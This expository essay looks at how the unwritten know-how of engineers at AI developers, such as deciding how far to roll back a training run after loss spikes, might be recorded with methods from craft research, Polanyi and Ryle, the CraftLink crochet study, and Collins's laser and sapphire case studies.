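# Recording the Unwritten Know-How of AI Developers' Engineers with Methods from Craft Research

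## Tacit knowledge and the work of training and releasing AI models

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Bakers, nurses and machinists have it, and so do the engineers who build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Researchers in several fields have methods for elicitation, which means getting an expert's knowledge into a form that other people can use. No published study seems to have tried these methods on engineers at a frontier developer, but the engineers' own accounts give a fair idea of what such a study could record.

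### How far to roll back

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A training run is one continuous attempt to train a model, often lasting weeks on thousands of chips. The run adjusts the model over hundreds of thousands of steps, and the loss gradually falls. Now and then the loss jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. Because runs go wrong, the software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. In a rollback, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training from there.

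*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, describes one such episode in unusual detail. Near step 199,555 of training the largest model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, 0.9 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of around 40 per cent. Giving all 250,624 tokens in the model's vocabulary equal probability would produce a loss of about 12.4, so at 18 the model was doing worse than chance.

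The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Of the ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there. A rollback to step 196,000 finally worked, at the loss of some 3,500 steps of about 34 million tokens each. The trouble later returned, and the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue.

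Much of the work of rolling back a training run follows a written rule. Every half hour a monitor checks the recent losses, and if ten steps in a row exceed 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2, it sends the run back to a recent checkpoint. The K2 Team could have limited repeated restarts but chose not to. Repeated failure at one step instead signals an engineer, "who then decides how far to roll back." The account of the episode gives the depth of each rollback but no reason for choosing step 196,000 over, say, 199,000 or 190,000.

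Published advice would not have settled the matter. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of biological sequences and text, reports that the developers left spikes alone and the loss recovered within a few steps. They compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on data the model had not trained on, and found no meaningful damage. *COPUS* (2026) describes an older remedy from Google's PaLM model, which had roughly 20 spikes. The remedy was to go back about 100 steps and skip the batch of data that set off the spike. *COPUS* also mentions a newer rule of thumb that narrow spikes recover unaided and wide ones need intervention.

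Researchers disagree about whether skipping the batch works. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that when batches were skipped, the fast spikes under study came back later. The researchers suspect that the spikes come from an underlying instability in the model and its optimizer (the part of the software that sizes each adjustment), rather than from individual batches. The K2 episode fits that explanation if the replay used the same data in the same order, since the same stretch of training went through after a deeper rollback. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), however, traces recurring spikes to duplicates in the data, which the team left in place because removing them would have been awkward. An engineer who sees the curve jump has to decide which cause is responsible, usually without much warning. In the K2 Team's largest model, the size of the adjustments (the gradient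 norm) showed hints of a coming spike only in the last ten steps before it.

### Knowing how, and being able to tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, named this kind of knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist who keeps their balance without being able to explain how, and who may even hold a wrong theory of it. Polanyi later wrote the better-known line "we can know more than we can tell."

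Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on its details, and cannot attend to those details at the same time without spoiling the performance. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. He argues that recognition works the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

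In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the open-source AI company Hugging Face describes a similar case from the training of its model SmolLM3. After the engineers changed the software that feeds data to the model, they thought the loss curve looked noisier. The difference "rang a bell" because a few years earlier they had traced small spikes to a fault in how their code shuffled documents. They checked and found that the new software was reading each document straight through, so one long, poor-quality file could fill a whole batch.

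Here, recognition came before the explanation, which fits in a paragraph. Polanyi accepts that people can turn their attention to the details of a skill and put some of them into words, as motion studies of skilled workers do. But he denies that the description is ever complete, because learners still have to discover for themselves how the details fit together. So an engineer who has never explained a judgement may or may not be able to, and the reason it went unwritten affects how to record it.

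In 1949, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," he wrote. In his best-known argument, a regress, he held that acting intelligently cannot always require consulting a truth first. Consulting a truth can itself be done well or badly, so doing it well would require consulting another truth first, and nobody would ever get started.

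Ryle's opponents, called intellectualists, hold that know-how is knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their main reply, which is that people can use facts without stopping to contemplate them, as a driver does when braking at a red light. Many intellectualists add that the facts must be held in a special, practical way. The debate continues, but someone recording an engineer's know-how does not need to settle it. Both sides accept that a person can watch a swimmer, be told truly "that is a way in which you could swim too," and still be unable to swim. Similarly, a document that seems clear to its writer may be useless to a newcomer, and the only way to find out is to have a newcomer try it.

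*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), written by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, begins with two navigators. The European charts a course and works to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, has only a destination, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to where he is going, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that everybody, including the European, acts like the Trukese navigator. She argues that a plan is something like a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it. Similarly, the plan for a training run fixes the data, the number of steps and the size of the adjustments, but leaves out what to do at step 199,538, which engineers decide when they can see how the run is going. Craft researchers call a skilled departure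 from the plan improvisation, and some record it with a "craft grammar" of seven patterns.

Suchman also points out that when people reconstruct their actions afterwards, they leave out the improvised parts and tell a story in which everyone followed the plan. Hugging Face criticises research papers for the same habit, which it calls "rosy retrospection". Lewis Tunstall, who leads the company's post-training team, writes in a lecture notice that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. These two statements come from the same company, so they are not independent evidence, but the K2 Team also complains that developers rarely release the decisions behind their models. Someone trying to learn this work from technical reports would therefore probably miss a good deal of it.

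### From raw text to a released model

The most complete public accounts come from developers who release their models openly. We can only infer whether engineers at the leading closed companies make decisions in the same way, though the stages of the work are much the same everywhere.

Developers start by preparing data. They gather web pages, code, books and papers, filter out the rubbish, and decide how much of each to use. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face began with 25 per cent code, because earlier research recommended it, but trial runs showed that this hurt the model's English. At 10 per cent, the English scores were no better than with no code, but the team included it anyway because it wanted a model that could program. The trial runs ruled out 25 per cent, but the team still had to decide how much English performance to risk for programming ability.

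Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. The typical judgement at this stage is how far to roll back training. Many developers then add a shorter phase called mid-training, which uses more carefully chosen data and longer documents.

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into something people can use. Engineers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the results. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a large reasoning model, identifies the balance between safety and helpfulness as a key difficulty, because safety training teaches a model to refuse requests and helpfulness training teaches it to comply. Someone has to decide how many harmless requests the model may wrongly refuse in order to refuse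 the dangerous ones.

Engineers also evaluate the model while it trains. About a trillion tokens into SmolLM3's planned 11 trillion, the loss was falling, the test scores were rising, and nothing in the logs looked wrong. But the model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), was doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had done at the same point. The engineers had tested nearly every other component beforehand, so they suspected the code that splits the model across chips, and they found the bug within a day. Parts of the model that should have started from different random numbers had started from the same ones. They restarted training from the beginning. They had saved checkpoints of the older model to compare against, but because the new model was still improving, somebody had to judge that its slow progress meant a defect.

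Before release, developers test for safety, partly through red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its failures. Microsoft AI does this throughout development and fixes the failures it finds. There is always another attack to try, so at some point a person has to judge that the remaining weaknesses are tolerable. After release, the people monitoring the model have less time to judge whether a troubling report is a one-off or a sign of a fault serious enough to restrict or withdraw the model.

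### The people who decide

If Nathan Lambert is right, fairly few people make these decisions. His Interconnects essay, *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, draws on his work on the Tülu 3 models and on off-the-record talks with leaders at frontier labs. He reports that the teams that regularly ship leading models keep their core modelling group small even as the company grows. According to him, the people training the models tell those above them what is possible, and the teams expect some runs to fail and do not overreact. He also describes a coveted skill in managing "yolo runs", large runs that gamble on changes nobody has fully tested.

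Outsiders cannot check the off-the-record part, but first-hand accounts support much of the rest. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. Failure is also routine, and the K2 Team rolled its largest model back 40 times during pretraining. The Tülu 3 team evaluated about a thousand checkpoints, most from experimental runs, which gives an idea of how much trial and error goes into one published recipe.

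The accounts disagree about yolo runs. Hugging Face tells its readers never to change anything without first testing that it helps, and Microsoft AI writes that "every decision must be testable". If developers worked like that, there would be less tacit knowledge to record. In one example, Microsoft AI compared its design with an alternative arrangement of the model's layers. To match the alternative, the existing design would have needed 3 per cent more arithmetic but 18 per cent less time. The team kept its design because it judged that time mattered more, and it wrote the reason down, so the judgement was not tacit.

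Testing still requires judgement. Microsoft AI warns that gains found in small models often shrink in large ones, so someone must decide when the small-scale evidence is good enough. Someone must also choose what to test. Hugging Face had left the code that splits work across chips untested because earlier results with it "made sense".

### Who wants the record, and what for

Developers have the most obvious interest in recording this know-how, because staff leave. Lambert regards some hoarding of information as close to inevitable "with the best employees holding so much know how". A developer wants a working recipe and hardly cares who made the original decision. In the K2 case, the recipe would cover the signs that a shallow restart will fail again, how far back to go, and what to check afterwards. A new engineer has to be able to act on it at night with the run stalled.

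An outside evaluator, an organisation that tests a model it did not build, has less use for the recipe. It would want to know which tests the developer ran, which bad results the staff explained away, and what made them uneasy about a model that scored well. For example, when SmolLM3 had trained on a trillion tokens, an evaluator who saw only its rising scores would have missed the one comparison that revealed the bug.

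Regulators need an account of how a particular decision was made. For a model release, that account covers who had the authority to decide, what evidence they had on the day, what options they considered and rejected, and whether anyone objected. Hugging Face mentions a narrower requirement, that firms in regulated industries may have to prove to regulators exactly what went into a model. A regulator probably cares little about training step 196,000 unless a rushed repair there later turned out to matter for safety.

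Researchers want to compare cases across developers, and failures are as useful for this as successes. In the first phase of the K2 Team's largest run, 69 per cent of the spike episodes happened on stretches of training that the team later discarded, so a history of the finished model alone would omit most of them. Some researchers also want the knowledge spread more widely. Hugging Face says it began training language models after GPT-3 because it feared that the know-how would stay within a few industry labs.

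One document will rarely serve all four. A recipe still works without names and dates, but a regulator's account is nearly useless without them. The detail that makes a recipe useful to a new colleague makes it just as useful to a competitor, so the developer will want to keep it secret and the researcher will have trouble getting it. An engineer who would happily tell a successor "I guessed, and it worked" may put it quite differently if a regulator will read the transcript.

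## How craft researchers record improvisation

*(De)composing Craft* (Batra, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a marked-up sourdough recipe to show what most craft records leave out. The printed kneading step is to stretch and fold the dough. Beside it, an experienced baker has noted that wetter dough needs a different movement, slap and fold. The note adds a departure from the standard step and the condition for making it. Someone new to sourdough would probably follow the printed step whatever the dough was like.

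Most of the researchers work at Cornell Tech in New York, and they wrote the paper for CSCW 2026, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. They complain that recipes, stitch patterns and video tutorials mostly give the steps that lead straight to the finished object and leave out the adjustments, failed attempts and repairs, where the skill shows. They take their idea of craft from David Pye, who called it "the workmanship of risk", in which the quality of the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care and remains at risk throughout the making. Pye's definition allows any technique or apparatus, so it does not limit craft to handwork.

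Batra and colleagues explain the baker's note with a distinction between rule-based and rule-bound practice. They credit it to sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The system of professions*, a book about how professions compete for the right to handle particular problems. A rule-bound practitioner follows an instruction as it stands, while a rule-based one starts from the same instruction but understands its purpose, and so knows when to change or break it. The baker who slaps the wet dough is still working from the recipe. Batra and colleagues compare this with jazz, where musicians can improvise because they share standards, scales and rhythms.

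A record of improvisation has to include the rule as well as the departure from it. A reader who learns only that a baker slapped the dough cannot tell whether this was a skilled adjustment, a habit or a slip.

### What sixteen craftspeople said

The team began with 13 exploratory interviews with people who work in wood, metal, fibre and other materials, and asked how the material affects the work. Documentation emerged as a theme, so they held three focused interviews about it with a machinist, a baker and a crocheter, whose crafts use technical sketches, recipes and stitch patterns respectively. All 16 people had at least five years' experience, and the interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

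Half of the 16 participants talked about improvising. A jewellery designer starts with 50 to 70 per cent of an image in mind and works out the rest by playing with the material. The baker usually writes changes on a recipe in pen, such as 70 grams of sugar instead of 90, but was reluctant to mark the recipe in case the change did not work. This is sensible in a kitchen, but it biases the record towards changes that succeed, so the next baker may repeat the ones that failed.

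The machinist explained that a photograph can show where the dies (the shaped tools that form the metal) go for a bend, but not that the machinist applied "a decent amount of force" in one place and a little less in another. A video may not show this either.

Filming also gets in the way of the work. The baker said it usually makes a task take two to three times longer, because of the hand-washing and the worry that the camera has died or lost focus. A knitter pointed out that a finger can block the view. Only four of the 16 used video, compared with 12 who took photographs and seven who wrote or sketched.

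Some craftspeople preferred to keep no record. A fibre artist with more than 50 years' experience does not write her patterns down, and has students stand next to her while she does the arithmetic. A sculptor decided he would never learn to knit from YouTube. He went to a workshop instead, where someone occasionally came by to tell him what he was doing slightly wrong, and then practised at home.

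The first author coded only the three focused interviews out of 16, which produced 198 codes under four themes. The team used the other 13 for context and supporting examples. The grammar's seven patterns therefore rest mainly on what one machinist, one baker and one crocheter told the team about their records.

Studies of this kind often have few participants. In *Demystifying Tacit Knowledge in Graphic Design*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten professional designers and collected 123 instances of tacit knowledge, such as arranging images so that they harmonise with the background. They broke each instance down into the element of the design, the designer's action and its purpose. This gives newcomers a good list of what designers attend to. It is less helpful for learning when in a job the designer noticed a problem and what they did next, which Batra and colleagues set out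 to record.

### Seven patterns

The seven patterns extend a theory from *Making grammars* (Knight and Stiny, 2015). Knight and Stiny started from shape grammars, which are sets of rules that generate designs by turning one shape into another, and adapted them to physical objects. They define making as doing and sensing with stuff to make things. In one of their examples, tying knots, the stuff is string, the things are knotted strings, the doing is looping and pulling, and the sensing is the touch of the hands as they grasp and regrip the string.

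Batra and colleagues object that this describes a task precisely but explains little of the maker's reasoning. A sequence of loops, pulls and grasps has no obvious place to record a knot that came out wrong, or the reason someone tied it differently the next time. Batra and colleagues keep Knight and Stiny's four elements and add patterns that connect them, including patterns that go backwards or off to the side. The examples in this table, for carving a wooden spoon, are theirs.

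| Pattern | What it records | Carving a wooden spoon |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity shift | How much detail a step needs: low, medium or high | Detailed marks during the initial carving |
| Reflective loop | The maker checks the material or tool and adjusts | Adjusting to changes in the grain |
| Note-to-self | A detail or reason that an observer would miss | The pressure on the tool |
| External link | A source outside the work itself | Scandinavian carving videos |
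| Segment | A stage that groups several steps | Rough shaping, detail work, finishing |
| Branch | A departure from the usual path, or an alternative to it | Deviating around a knot in the wood |
| Revision loop | The maker undoes or corrects earlier work | Correcting an inaccurate mark |

Reflective loops, branches and revision loops come closest to recording improvisation. In a reflective loop, a machine knitter who has finished the first few rows pulls out a needle to check the tension, and may then turn the tension dial. The work continues, but the material has influenced the next step. A branch records a different way of doing the step, such as an alternative fold meant to make a paper crane more stable. In a revision loop, the knitter sees that a design choice does not fit what they had in mind and unravels a few rows, which an ordinary knitting pattern would leave out. Engineers do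 much the same when they roll a training run back to an earlier checkpoint.

The boundaries between labels are not always clear. Adjusting to a change in the grain counts as a reflective loop and deviating around a knot counts as a branch, though in both cases the carver is responding to the wood. Two people labelling the same video could easily disagree. We do not know how often they would, because in the trial of the grammar a model proposed the labels and one expert corrected them.

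The other four patterns mostly help a reader to use the record. Different readers need different amounts of detail. The fibre artist who keeps no patterns, for example, owns Japanese sewing patterns that come without sizes and a Scandinavian craft book that does not explain the techniques, presumably because its readers already know them. Granularity shifts let a record describe each hand movement of a cast-on (the first row of loops on the needles) for a beginner and simply name the technique for an experienced knitter. Segments let the reader see the stages of a job before the individual steps. External links point to sources such as an origami pattern book.

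Notes-to-self are for whatever doesn't fit the other patterns, including why the maker did something. They are modeled on the machinist's remark that a bend took "a decent amount of force." The next machinist can learn from such a note that force matters there, but not how hard to push.

The term "grammar" overstates what the seven patterns do. A person or a computer can apply the rules of a shape grammar to produce new designs, but the patterns produce nothing on their own and are closer to labels for annotating work that someone has already done. Batra and colleagues would probably not object, since they want a shared language for describing departures rather than a script for making them.

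### From narrated video to graph

The team tried out the grammar by building CraftLink, a web tool that turns a video of someone working into a graph of the job. The expert films the work and talks through their actions, thoughts and decisions. The camera can stay still or move, and the expert can use it to point things out.

Suchman observed that people leave out the improvised parts when they reconstruct their actions, and Batra and colleagues have a similar worry about retrospective accounts. Having experts talk while they work avoids this problem. But if Polanyi was right that attending to the details of a skilled performance can spoil it, having to put every movement into words may change how they work. An expert's narration can also be wrong even when it is confident and sincere. Endow and Torres (2023), in *Tacit Descriptions*, mention research in which skilled practitioners vigorously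 denied doing a task in the way that a video showed them doing it.

The expert uploads the unedited video, and a multimodal model (one that handles video and sound as well as text) analyses it. The team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. Their prompt defines each element and pattern and gives examples, and the model returns structured data with a time for each event. The prompt also requires the result to cover the whole video and link every event, with a path from the first event to the last. These constraints make the graph easier to navigate, but they may also lead the model to connect barely related steps.

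CraftLink then draws the data as a graph. The basic unit is an equation such as T₁ + D₁ = T₂, where T is a thing and D is something the maker does to it. In one of the paper's examples, where a cook adds onions to pasta sauce, T₁ could be the plain sauce, D₁ adding the onions and T₂ the sauce with onions. A two-way arrow connects each reflective loop to a thing, because the thing's state affects what the maker does next. Clicking any part of the graph takes the viewer to that moment in the video.

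Next, the expert corrects the graph by editing, deleting or adding nodes, and writes notes on it. The model has only the video's images and sound to work from, so if the expert changed the tension without saying why, this is the last chance to add the reason. The links also need checking, because CraftLink adds Google search results to the references it detects in the video, and the expert may never have read some of those pages.

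Finally, another craftsperson opens a read-only copy, which shows the graph alongside the video. They can collapse the segments, choose how much detail to see, and compare their own way of working with the expert's.

### Seven crocheters

The team tested CraftLink in April 2025 with seven people who had each crocheted for at least five years. Each participant chose a technique that showed their skill and filmed themselves for 15 to 20 minutes while narrating. At least a day later, they joined an hour-long video call in which they corrected the graph of their video, filled in a survey and answered questions about how well the graph captured their work.

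Each participant then spent about ten minutes on the previous participant's graph. The first participant used one from a pilot study instead. The researchers asked participants what they thought the other person was doing, whether any decisions were interesting or surprising, and what they would do differently. A second survey and interview followed.

All seven experts valued being able to vary the level of detail. One said that a reader who has never made a magic circle, a loop that often begins a round piece of crochet, needs a lot of detail. Another wanted the main steps first, because too much detail might confuse people. A third noticed while correcting the graph that the video never mentioned the number of rows, and planned to include it next time. This last case is encouraging because the expert knew the number but noticed the omission only after seeing their explanation as a graph.

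All seven participants also valued the format's flexibility. Four said they crocheted freehand more than from a pattern, and one of these said they did not know the proper terms for writing a pattern. A tool that starts from a video suits people like this because they do not have to write instructions from scratch. Participants also liked having a revision history that included failed attempts.

The knowledge the graph could not convey was mostly physical, such as the feel of the yarn's tension and the intuitive shaping of a stitch. One participant called this loss an "unavoidable trade-off". Batra and colleagues agree, and expect similar trouble with glassblowing and ceramics. They regard apprenticeship as the best way to pass on a craft, because the learner can ask questions and the expert can respond during the work. Other researchers have learned a craft themselves to document it, as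 Nicola Wood did with master craftsmen.

The fourth participant reviewed the third participant's graph, and both found it unclear. The third participant had made the video and had the chance to correct the graph, so the reviewer's lack of background knowledge cannot fully explain the problem. More likely, the model misinterpreted the video or CraftLink drew the workflow badly, and editing did not fix the result. A newer model might misinterpret videos less often, but that would not necessarily help if a graph of nodes and arrows is a poor way to show some kinds of work.

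### How much the trial can support

Experienced crocheters in the trial could use the tool, and most of their comments on it were favourable. The trial does not show whether the tool helped anyone crochet better, because the readers described what they thought the other person was doing but did not try it themselves. They were also experts who could fill many of the gaps from their own experience, so a beginner might have found the same graphs baffling.

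The study also didn't compare the graph with ordinary documentation, so the positive results are hard to interpret. The readers had the video as well as the graph, and they may have learned mostly from the video. A fairer test would have given some readers only the video, or a written pattern, and asked everyone the same questions.

Still, video alone leaves much open to interpretation. Endow and Torres asked 73 people online to describe short clips in fewer than five words. The clips showed clay at five stages of preparation and five ways of using a whisk. People noticed different things in the same clip, and some described things it did not contain, such as sounds. This suggests that labels and notes could help, though it doesn't show whether CraftLink's do.

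The study had seven participants, but only five of their graphs went from an expert to a reader in the way CraftLink intends. Each participant reviewed the previous participant's graph, so six graphs had one reader each and the last had none. A software bug also lost the second participant's corrections, and the researchers rebuilt them from a recording of the interview before the third participant saw the graph. With only one reader per graph, it is hard to tell whether confusion came from the graph or from the reader.

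The participants came from the researchers' personal networks and from earlier projects with local craft communities. Batra and colleagues defend this choice because expert crocheters are hard to recruit and the study needed trust. That is reasonable, but people who know the researchers may also be kinder about their software. The team also began its analysis of the crocheters' comments with codes drawn from the interviews behind the grammar. They added codes as they went, finishing with 77, but starting with those codes made it easier to find support for the grammar than problems with it.

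Mistakes in crochet are also easy to undo. Someone who dislikes a row can pull it out and reuse the yarn, so revising wastes little and is easy to film. A machinist who cuts too deep has ruined the part. People may be less willing to record their mistakes when the mistakes are expensive, but we can't tell from the trial. The lead author's next study, Batra, Zunder and colleagues (2026), in *Convivial Fabrication*, includes metalworkers and woodworkers, but it consists of 23 interviews about tools and materials and does not test the grammar again.

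### Who sees the video, and who decides

CraftLink sends each video to Google, and the participants consented to this beforehand. Some craftspeople worry that AI companies will train models on their videos, so the researchers encouraged participants to adjust how they filmed. Three of the seven chose camera angles that left out their faces. Batra and colleagues suggest that future tools could run a model offline, so that the video never reaches an outside company. Other craftspeople would still see the finished record, however.

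The researchers address ownership largely by relying on the community's existing habits. All seven participants had shared their knowledge before, and one often posts crochet videos on Instagram. They could also edit their graphs before anyone else saw them, which let them decide what to share. Batra and colleagues want future tools to preserve this choice.

This choice leaves the reader unable to tell whether a gap in the graph is something the expert forgot, could not express or preferred to keep private. The choice also depends on the crocheters' unusual freedom. They had picked the technique themselves and did not need an employer's permission to show it, and the worst likely consequence of leaving a mistake in the video was some embarrassment in front of another crocheter.

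## Sorting what is unwritten by why it is unwritten

The right method for recording a piece of know-how depends on why nobody has written it down. A better interview will not help if the engineer's employer forbids an answer. Engineers who don't know how they do something can't explain it even when they are allowed to speak.

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied how physicists learn from one another since 1970. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, counts as tacit whatever scientists pass on by personal contact rather than in formulae, diagrams or instructions, and distinguishes five kinds:

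- Concealed knowledge: the expert does not want to give away the tricks of the trade, or the journal has no room for them.
- Mismatched salience: a difficult new experiment has countless variables that might matter, and expert and learner attend to different ones. The expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: words, diagrams and photographs fail to convey it, but pointing, demonstrating or feeling succeeds.
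- Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something in a certain way without realising that it matters. A visitor may pick up the habit without either of them noticing.
- Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge: people do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language. Collins thinks they can learn it only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

Concealed knowledge has little philosophical interest for Collins, because only reluctance or lack of space keeps it from the reader. But it is probably the first thing to check for when recording know-how at a company.

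### The TEA laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 but did not announce it until early 1970, because the work was classified. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports what he learned from interviews at these laboratories and five in North America.

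The laser was not large, and its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The first journal article appeared in June 1970, and many more followed. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. Of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins traced, four involved a person moving for a long period. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

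Some of the trouble was secrecy. One scientist told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Scientists who wanted to hold something back usually answered questions but volunteered nothing, which worked because visitors did not know what to ask. So concealment and mismatched salience can be hard to tell apart, even in a single conversation.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example that involved no secrecy. The laser would not work if the lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode was too long, because its inductance (which resists rapid changes in current) would be too high. A circuit diagram shows that the two parts connect but not how far apart they are. People who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, while those who had seen a working laser used a metal frame to hold it up near the electrode.

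Laboratories could also make the opposite mistake. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, giving the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

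This is a small study of one device. Contact was not always enough. One British group outside the sample built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up. Even the laboratories that taught others did not fully understand why their own lasers worked, so even candid interviews with their staff would have missed some of what mattered.

### The sapphire measurements

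A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. By the standard formula, the time a vibration takes to shrink to half its size is

*t* = (ln 2 × *Q*) / (π × *f*),

where *f* is the number of vibrations per second. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at that Q the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, which gives less than five minutes. The result mattered to physicists who were planning gravitational-wave detectors and wanted mirrors with a very high Q. Some of them doubted the Russian figures, and others wondered whether Moscow had special crystals.

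In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. The group still trusted him because they had seen how carefully he worked. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after a week and about 90 hours in the laboratory they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

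The main difficulty was hanging the crystal from a thread without losing energy to the thread. Before each measurement, the Glasgow group had pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final run, so he could try more arrangements. He also used a much shorter thread. Collins counts both tricks as concealed knowledge, mismatched salience or a mixture of the two. A diagram in the Moscow group's book showed a short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic, as the laser builders did with the position of the capacitor.

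The book also mentioned that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but it could not specify the amount. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that some people's skin worked better than others', so their notebook recorded switches between "Fred-grease" and "George-grease". Collins places the greasing under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge. He found no uncognised knowledge passing between the groups, because they already shared a scientific language.

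The Glasgow group said they mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, but Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days. Collins therefore suggests that papers report how hard a result was to obtain, including the months spent, the number of failed runs and how often the method works now. The K2 Team's report does something similar by mentioning more than forty failed resumes from one checkpoint. An engineer who has read that is less likely to give up on a rollback, or on the whole run, after three failures.

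### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins later rearranged his list into three kinds. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he describes one of them, relational tacit knowledge, as tacit "for no deep reason." Someone is keeping a secret, for example, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to know. People could put this knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time. He now thinks that a lot of what the laser builders knew was relational. *Troubling the Tacit* (Amidon, 2022), a review of the book in which Collins sets out the scheme, lists concealed, ostensive, mismatched and unrecognised knowledge as varieties of relational tacit knowledge.

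Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, belongs to the body. Collins thinks science could in principle explain it, though the explanation would not enable the cyclist to describe it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living or working in the group. How to negotiate traffic, for example, differs between countries, while changing gear is much the same everywhere. In another of his examples, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins does not foresee anyone putting this kind of knowledge fully into words.

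Engineers who train models do little work with their hands, so somatic knowledge probably matters less to them than to a baker, though recognising a bad training curve at a glance may be a similar skill. Collective knowledge matters a good deal, because whether a model sounds condescending or refuses too many harmless requests depends on what its users and its developer find acceptable, which changes over time.

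Language models also complicate Collins's account. He used speaking one's native language as his example of something people can learn only by apprenticeship, yet models now write fluently after training on text, without anyone giving them the rules. He may still be right that nobody can write the rules down. But recorded judgements from an expert, such as which of two answers has the better tone, may pass on some of the skill without an explanation.

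### Telling the reasons apart

Collins notes that all kinds of tacit knowledge look the same to someone who lacks them, and that they mostly occur together. It makes sense to start with the easiest check. The interviewer can ask whether the engineer is free to answer, then put the question plainly, then ask for a demonstration, and then compare what the engineer said with a record of what they did. Learning whatever is still missing probably requires working alongside the engineer. Nobody seems to have tested this order on AI developers.

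An engineer's fluent explanation of a decision may still be wrong. *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt's guide to getting knowledge from experts, warns that they often make a perfectly valid decision and then give a spurious reason for it. Sounding right is weak evidence that a reason is the real one. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) tried their methods on people who knew nothing about the subject, and these people produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. An engineer's rule for how far to roll back might be equally plausible and have little to do with what the engineer does.

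Amidon's work with firefighters shows how a recording can reveal knowledge that people don't realise they have. He filmed a crew searching a building in a training exercise and watched the silent video with them. The crew kept stopping for 5 to 30 seconds, but they remembered moving continuously and could not explain the pauses. When Amidon added the sound, he found that they stopped whenever their commander came on the radio. The crew then explained that they could not hear the commander over the noise of their own work. In an interview without the video, they would have confidently and wrongly described a search without pauses. For an engineer, the equivalent might be to line up the chat messages from a difficult night with the loss curve.

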